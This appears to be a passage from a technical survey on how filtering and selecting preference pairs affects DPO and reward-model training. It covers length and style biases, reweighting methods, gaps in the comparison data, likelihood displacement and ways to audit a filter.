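Selecting responses by score can create a length imbalance even when one model writes all of them. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses to each prompt from a DPO-trained model. They used the response with the highest implicit reward as the chosen one and the response with the lowest as the rejected one. The chosen responses were 1,031 characters longer on average. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the model's first round of DPO, chosen and rejected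 responses were almost equal in length.

To correct this, they subtracted 0.023 per character from each response's reward before choosing the pairs. Of the penalties they tried, this one brought the average length difference closest to zero, at −21 characters. The average can be near zero even when different kinds of prompt have opposite imbalances, as with the headings in maths and chat.

Other scoring models produce much smaller imbalances. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 4,969. The reward model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Length clearly played a part, but *PIKA* reasonably concludes that it wasn't the dominant factor.

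Selection can also favour short responses. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) examined three methods of estimating each pair's influence on a target dataset, here science, maths and coding questions. They applied the methods to 155,577 human preferences and checked how often the shorter response had won among the pairs each method kept.

| Pairs kept | Shorter response wins | Test loss |
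|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by TracIn | 80.6% | 1.74 |
| Top 10% by influence functions | 57.2% | 1.76 |
| Top 10% by TRAK | 45.3% | 1.02 |
| Random 10% | 39.9% | – |
| All | 40.3% | – |

TracIn kept 20% of the pairs in which the shorter response had won, but only about 3% of the others. A team that looked only at the scores would have no reason to suspect this. When the methods kept 90% of the pairs, the shorter response had won in 40–42% of those kept, close to the original rate.

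The high test losses probably have causes other than the length imbalance, and Driss and colleagues don't claim that the imbalance caused them. The models trained on the top 10% were often confidently wrong, since giving every response the same reward would produce a loss of only 0.69. Selecting pairs with influence functions shifted the length balance much less than TracIn did, yet produced a slightly higher loss. The team also repeated the selected pairs to match the size of the full dataset, which encourages overfitting.

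Comparing a selection rule with selection by length alone can show whether the rule works only because it favours long responses. Qi and colleagues, who keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, compared their rule with keeping the longest 10% of pairs. Training on the longest pairs gave better results than training on random pairs, but clearly worse results than training on the small-margin pairs.

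Developers can also correct the scoring model before selecting pairs. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths in that model's training data and adds a length penalty to its loss. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that such corrections often go too far. It proposes that length shouldn't affect the reward when two answers are equally correct, which is a narrower goal than ignoring length altogether.

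### How a mild imbalance grows

Reward models often favour a feature more strongly than the people who labelled their training data do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied reward models trained on Skywork's preference dataset. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared which versions people chose with which versions the reward models scored higher. The five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

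The evidence is clearer for jargon than for lists. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with people's majority choice more than half the time. When only one response in a training pair used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred the list version of a rewritten response 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often.

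Some magnification comes from how reward models rank responses. If responses with jargon win 54.4% of comparisons and nothing else differs, the best-fitting reward gives jargon a bonus of 0.18. This small bonus is enough to rank the response with jargon first every time two responses are otherwise identical. A language model trained to the optimum against this reward with β = 0.1 would multiply its odds of using jargon by about six.

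Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding new pairs. They kept the original chosen response and rewrote the rejected one to exaggerate a feature, which trained the reward model not to score a response higher for having that feature. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features for which the original models' preference had been no stronger than people's.

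### Reweighting pairs to remove a bias

A team can change how much each pair counts instead of adding or discarding pairs. Driss and colleagues calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the trained model's loss on a trusted dataset, then adjust the weights and repeat. On the science, maths and coding questions, this gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best rule that discarded pairs.

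To reduce length and formatting biases, *Patterning in Practice* sets its weights using RM-Bench, a benchmark with three versions of each answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that relies on style will do well on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

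The method first trains a reward model on all the pairs, then samples many slightly different versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well. If the versions with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibility of a test loss φ to a training pair z measures this:

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big]$$

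Here ℓ_z is the loss on the pair and L is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower φ. The researchers then specify how they want the three test losses to change and solve for the smallest adjustment to the weights that would achieve it:

$$\text{weight of pair } j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

The matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, dμ lists the desired changes and α sets the strength. In the main experiment, dμ was +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, so the researchers accepted a higher loss on Easy comparisons to reduce reliance on style. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value.

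They applied this to 74,508 pairs from Skywork's dataset and retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. A second version used separate targets for five kinds of prompt. The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Test | Unweighted | One target for all prompts | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
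| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The original model did worse than guessing on Hard comparisons. Reweighting with one target for all prompts raised its accuracy by 14.2 points. The gain was 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

The method also made the model less accurate on safety prompts that it should answer rather than refuse. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. By working against length, the method had weakened the evidence that a helpful answer is better than a needless refusal. Resetting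 those weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons.

The weights from the single target had a correlation of only −0.23 with the difference in word count, and reweighting by length alone did far worse, so they didn't simply penalise length. The version with separate targets gave less weight to pairs in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen response and a base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, wrote the rejected one. These pairs generally helped the reward model, but helped it most on Easy comparisons, as one might expect when one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one.

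The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the improvement, so the gains on it may overstate how well the method removes style bias elsewhere. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but they consulted it when choosing their settings, and accuracy on it fell in both versions. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

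## Behaviour that receives no training signal

A filter can remove all the evidence about a kind of behaviour from the data. The training loss is then unaffected by that behaviour, which depends instead on the model's starting point and on what it learns from other pairs. Some pairs that pass the filter also stop providing a training signal early in training.

### Prompts that drop out

In the simplest case, the filter removes every pair for a prompt. Suppose a pipeline samples four answers to each prompt and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 2. On 50 prompts about drug doses, the model always advises the user to see a doctor, and the judge gives every answer a 5, so these prompts yield no pairs. If training on other prompts makes the model more direct, its answers about doses may become more direct too, and nothing in the loss counteracts the change. A test set built with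 the same filter would contain no dose questions either.

### Groups that are never compared

Suppose four answers to the rice question have 10, 12, 40 and 50 tokens, and a filter keeps a pair only if the longer answer is at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. The filter leaves two pairs, the two short answers and the two long ones. If the longer answer wins each pair with log-odds of 1, rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 fit the data perfectly, but so do rewards of 0, 1, 5 and 6. The data determine the reward gap within each pair but not the offset between the pairs. In use, at β = 0.1, an offset of only 0.5 multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 150.

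Pukdee and colleagues relate this problem to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. Connectivity is proportional to this value when every response has its own reward and the test compares all responses equally. Adding a few pairs that bridge the separate pieces raises connectivity only a little. If 5% of the comparisons joined the 12-token answer to the 40-token one, connectivity would rise from 0 to 0.07, compared with 1 if training compared all six pairs equally often.

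### Features that never differ within a pair

Suppose the reward is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × citation, where each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. The loss depends only on differences between the two responses in a pair, so a feature with the same value in both cancels out. The vector Δ lists a pair's differences in the two features, and the matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ across pairs, summarizes these differences.

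Let the candidate pairs be divided equally among four kinds. The responses differ only in accuracy, only in citation, in both with the accurate response citing a source, or in both with the inaccurate one citing a source. A filter then keeps a pair only if both responses cite a source or neither does:

$$\Sigma_{\text{all}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{kept}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

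The zero in the bottom right corner means w₂ has no effect on the loss. For a linear reward, Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2). This eigenvalue is also zero here if the test pairs resemble the unfiltered ones. If citation-only pairs made up 2% of the kept data, training could estimate w₂, but imprecisely. With 10,000 pairs and nearly even labels, the standard error would be about 0.14 for w₂ and 0.02 for w₁.

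Training also can't separate two features that always change together. If the filter keeps only pairs in which the accurate response is also the one with a source, every entry of Σ is 1, and the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent starting from zero would give both features the same weight, so the reward would be the same for an accurate answer without a source and an inaccurate answer with one.

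### Failures that are never compared

CuratorKIT requires each pair to have one response above its quality threshold and one below it, so no pair contains two bad responses or two good ones. In principle, a Bradley–Terry model can still rank two bad responses by how often each loses to good ones. If a good response beats a rude one 98% of the time and a dangerous one 99.9% of the time, the log-odds are 3.9 and 6.9, and the difference implies that the rude response would beat the dangerous one 95% of the time.

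This inference needs a lot of data. In 200 comparisons of each kind, the good response would lose to the rude one about four times and would probably never lose to the dangerous one. Twenty direct comparisons between the two failures would be more informative. If the labels come from a judge's fixed scores, the good response always wins, and the indirect evidence disappears. The missing evidence matters most on prompts that the model can't answer well, because its output will be some kind of failure and training has not established which kind is worse.

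A synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues comes close to this situation. They drew rejected responses with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is the true reward, between −1 and 1. They call the rejected responses easy negatives when α is below zero and hard negatives when it is above zero. But to keep the target reward the same, they drew the chosen responses with probability proportional to e^((α+1)r), so at α = −16 both responses come mostly from the bottom of the reward range, and at α = 16 both come mostly from the top.

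| α | Typical pair | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | Two bad responses | 0.033 |
| −4 | Mostly low-scoring responses | 0.957 |
| −0.5 | A broad mixture | 3.967 |
| 0 | A broad mixture | 3.280 |
| 4 | Mostly high-scoring responses | 0.489 |
| 16 | Two good responses | 0.006 |

This version of connectivity uses a different scale, so its values can exceed 1. The estimates at the extremes are noisy but far below those in the middle. Accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was very low. Training only on pairs from one end of the range therefore left the network unable to rank the rest of the range, even though every label agreed with the true reward.

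More varied comparisons don't always help. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true reward gaps were large. When the gaps were small, their size was the limiting factor.

### Pairs that are already satisfied

A pair can pass the filter and still have almost no influence on training, because its weight in DPO decreases as its implicit margin grows. In the table, m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so the implicit margin is βm.

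| Gain m | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | below 10⁻¹¹ |

A larger β makes the training signal from each pair stronger at first but also makes it fade sooner. Suppose a filter keeps 10,000 pairs, and 9,500 of them compare a fluent answer with gibberish. Once the model has learned to avoid gibberish, it learns from only about 500 of the pairs.

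A pair's weight depends on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, not on how likely either response is. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 30 and that of the rejected one falls by 80, the gap has widened by 50. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight is then about 1% of its initial value, so training on the pair does almost nothing to make the chosen response likely again. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem as one equation with two unknowns. The loss fixes a relation between the two probabilities, and both can fall towards zero while satisfying it.

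### What fills the gap

Standard DPO leaves the probability of any response outside the labelled pairs free to change. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into two parts. One raises or lowers the probability of each labelled response according to how often it wins, and the other is a regulariser that holds the model near its reference model. Standard DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled pairs. If it covered every possible response, all unlabelled and tied responses would keep their reference probabilities, up to a common factor.

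The regulariser doesn't use preference labels, so it could in principle include responses from pairs that a filter discarded. To save computation, Guo and colleagues approximate it by treating all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

Training on a preference pair also changes the probability of unlabelled responses, because the same parameters produce every response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this effect on 64 prompts. One gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely, along with responses similar in meaning, and hardly affected unrelated ones. When training used many pairs, updates from one pair interfered with related responses in other pairs.

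A learned preference may not carry over to responses with similar meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained from the same six language models on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code, but they usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately, which the paper attributes to a greater reliance on particular words. If a filter removes most responses in one language, DPO may therefore transfer less of what it learned from other languages than a reward model would.

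Correct ranking also doesn't imply that a model can produce the better response. In another of their experiments, a small model learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model didn't generate any correct routes.

### Length beyond the training data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report an early example of extrapolation in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF dialogues and TL;DR summaries. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

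The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on answers generated by the trained model. A check on the original pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

The correlation between implicit reward and answer length is partly arithmetic. For text sampled from the trained model, the log ratio in the implicit reward is positive on average at each token, so its sum tends to be larger for longer answers. This doesn't explain why the answers became so long. A likely reason is that the data slightly favoured long answers but contained few that were long enough to show where the advantage ends.

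Park and colleagues corrected for length by adding α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the implicit margin in the loss, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. This gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won. On the dialogues, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of the model's answers in the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the correction, the win rate kept improving and ended higher, and the answers were about half as long.

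Under Olmo 3's 100-token cap on length differences, any preference between chat answers that differ by 1,000 tokens is likewise an extrapolation.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also move probability to responses that are neither the chosen nor the rejected one in a pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses while the training loss improves. The effect is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on it.

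Razin and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained it to prefer "No" to the near-synonym "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the words that became more likely included its opposite, "Yes". When they trained the model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

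Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a simple condition for when this happens. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small DPO step on one pair,

$$\text{change in }\log\pi(y_w)\;\propto\;\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,\qquad \text{change in }\log\pi(y_l)\;\propto\;\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_l\|^2$$

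The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses usually point in partly the same direction, so making the rejected response less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. If the gradients have lengths 1 (chosen) and 2 (rejected) and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The gap grows by 2.6, as intended, but both responses become less likely. With the weight on the rejected response reduced to 0.8, the changes would be +0.04 and −2.0. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration method rebalances the two weights in this way during training. It often kept the chosen response from becoming less likely, and it improved benchmark results in several settings.

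*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the lost probability moves towards responses outside the training data, and a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that responses which were already likely are especially prone to gain it. Filtering out every pair that contains a common kind of bad response is therefore especially risky.

*Unintentional Unalignment* shows how serious this can be with an experiment in which training meant only to increase refusals reduced them. The researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most of the prompts. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct,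 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score to find the pairs responsible. They add up the model's hidden embeddings (its internal representations of the text) across each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts displacement. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of chosen responses fell more in subsets with higher scores, while the number of edits separating the two responses barely predicted the size of the fall.

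Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals, and so did keeping up to 15%. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it but raised the refusal rate less. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so it also removed the evidence about which of two refusals is better. Losing that evidence is probably acceptable to a safety team if it prevents the fall in refusals.

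Dropping similar pairs isn't always necessary. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that these pairs may hold useful local information, even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it. Pang and colleagues keep them by switching to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Displacement may be harmless in many cases. Razin and colleagues note that DPO regularly improves general instruction-following, where the responses that gain probability may be as good as the chosen one.

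### How to audit a filter

An audit needs a record of every candidate pair, its scores and the rule that removed it. The team can then compare the pairs before and after filtering:

| Possible gap | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Prompts with no pair | Share of prompts that keep at least one pair, by topic |
| Groups never compared | Number of kept pairs that join each two kinds of response |
| Features that never differ | How much each feature differs within kept pairs |
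| Failures never compared | Number of kept pairs with two bad or two good responses |
| Satisfied pairs | Share of pairs whose weight is near zero partway through training |

Breaking the counts down by topic is important because a low overall loss can include the loss of nearly all the prompts on one topic. If a filter drops 20% of 2,000 cooking prompts and 90% of 100 prompts about drug doses, the overall loss is only 23%. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is a useful model for this check. They ranked all the pairs by similarity score, marked each as two refusals, two compliant answers or one of each, and showed where the cut-off fell.

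Simple counts can miss gaps in features that nobody thought to list. A broader check is to measure connectivity for a linear reward on a language model's embeddings. The team computes Σ for the kept pairs and for a sample of the pairs expected in use, then finds the smallest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. This eigenvector gives the direction in which the kept pairs vary least relative to the sample from expected use. The team can then start by reading the discarded pairs that differ most along that direction. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a more flexible class of rewards cannot have higher connectivity, so a low result for the linear class is already a warning.

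They used this calculation, with embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to compare four datasets on UltraFeedback test pairs. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, focus on safety, while the test covers general instructions. The large average margins of these two datasets did not reveal this mismatch.

The absolute values are hard to interpret. Connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. Connectivity depends on the smallest of thousands of eigenvalues, which is probably very sensitive to sampling error. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing filters on the same candidate pool, with equal numbers of kept pairs, than for setting a minimum score.

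The most direct test is to hold out a random sample of the discarded pairs and measure how accurately the trained model ranks them, reporting results separately for each reason for discarding. A model trained on a random subset of the unfiltered pairs, equal in size to the filtered set, gives a baseline. Low accuracy on the discarded pairs could mean that the filter removed something useful or that their labels are wrong, so people who played no part in the filtering should relabel the sample. For pairs they consider ties, the test is whether the model's implicit margin is close to zero.

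However, ranking accuracy doesn't measure displacement, so the team also needs to track the log-probability of chosen responses during training and sample new outputs on prompts that lost all their pairs. Comparing these outputs with the reference model's outputs on length, language and refusal rate would show whether behaviour has drifted where training had no direct influence.

If an audit finds a gap, the developers can exempt the affected behaviour from the filter. Cardoso and colleagues did this in advance for transcriptions that repeat the same text until they hit the length limit. Their filter kept these looping outputs as rejected examples whenever possible. Across five models, each tested on 496 pages, DPO reduced looping outputs from 117 to 35. Most of the reduction came from Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 80 to 20, and the counts for some of the other models were too small to be reliable.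 Transcription quality stayed about the same or improved slightly for four models and fell from 0.819 to 0.793 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The team didn't train a version without the exemption, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the exemption.
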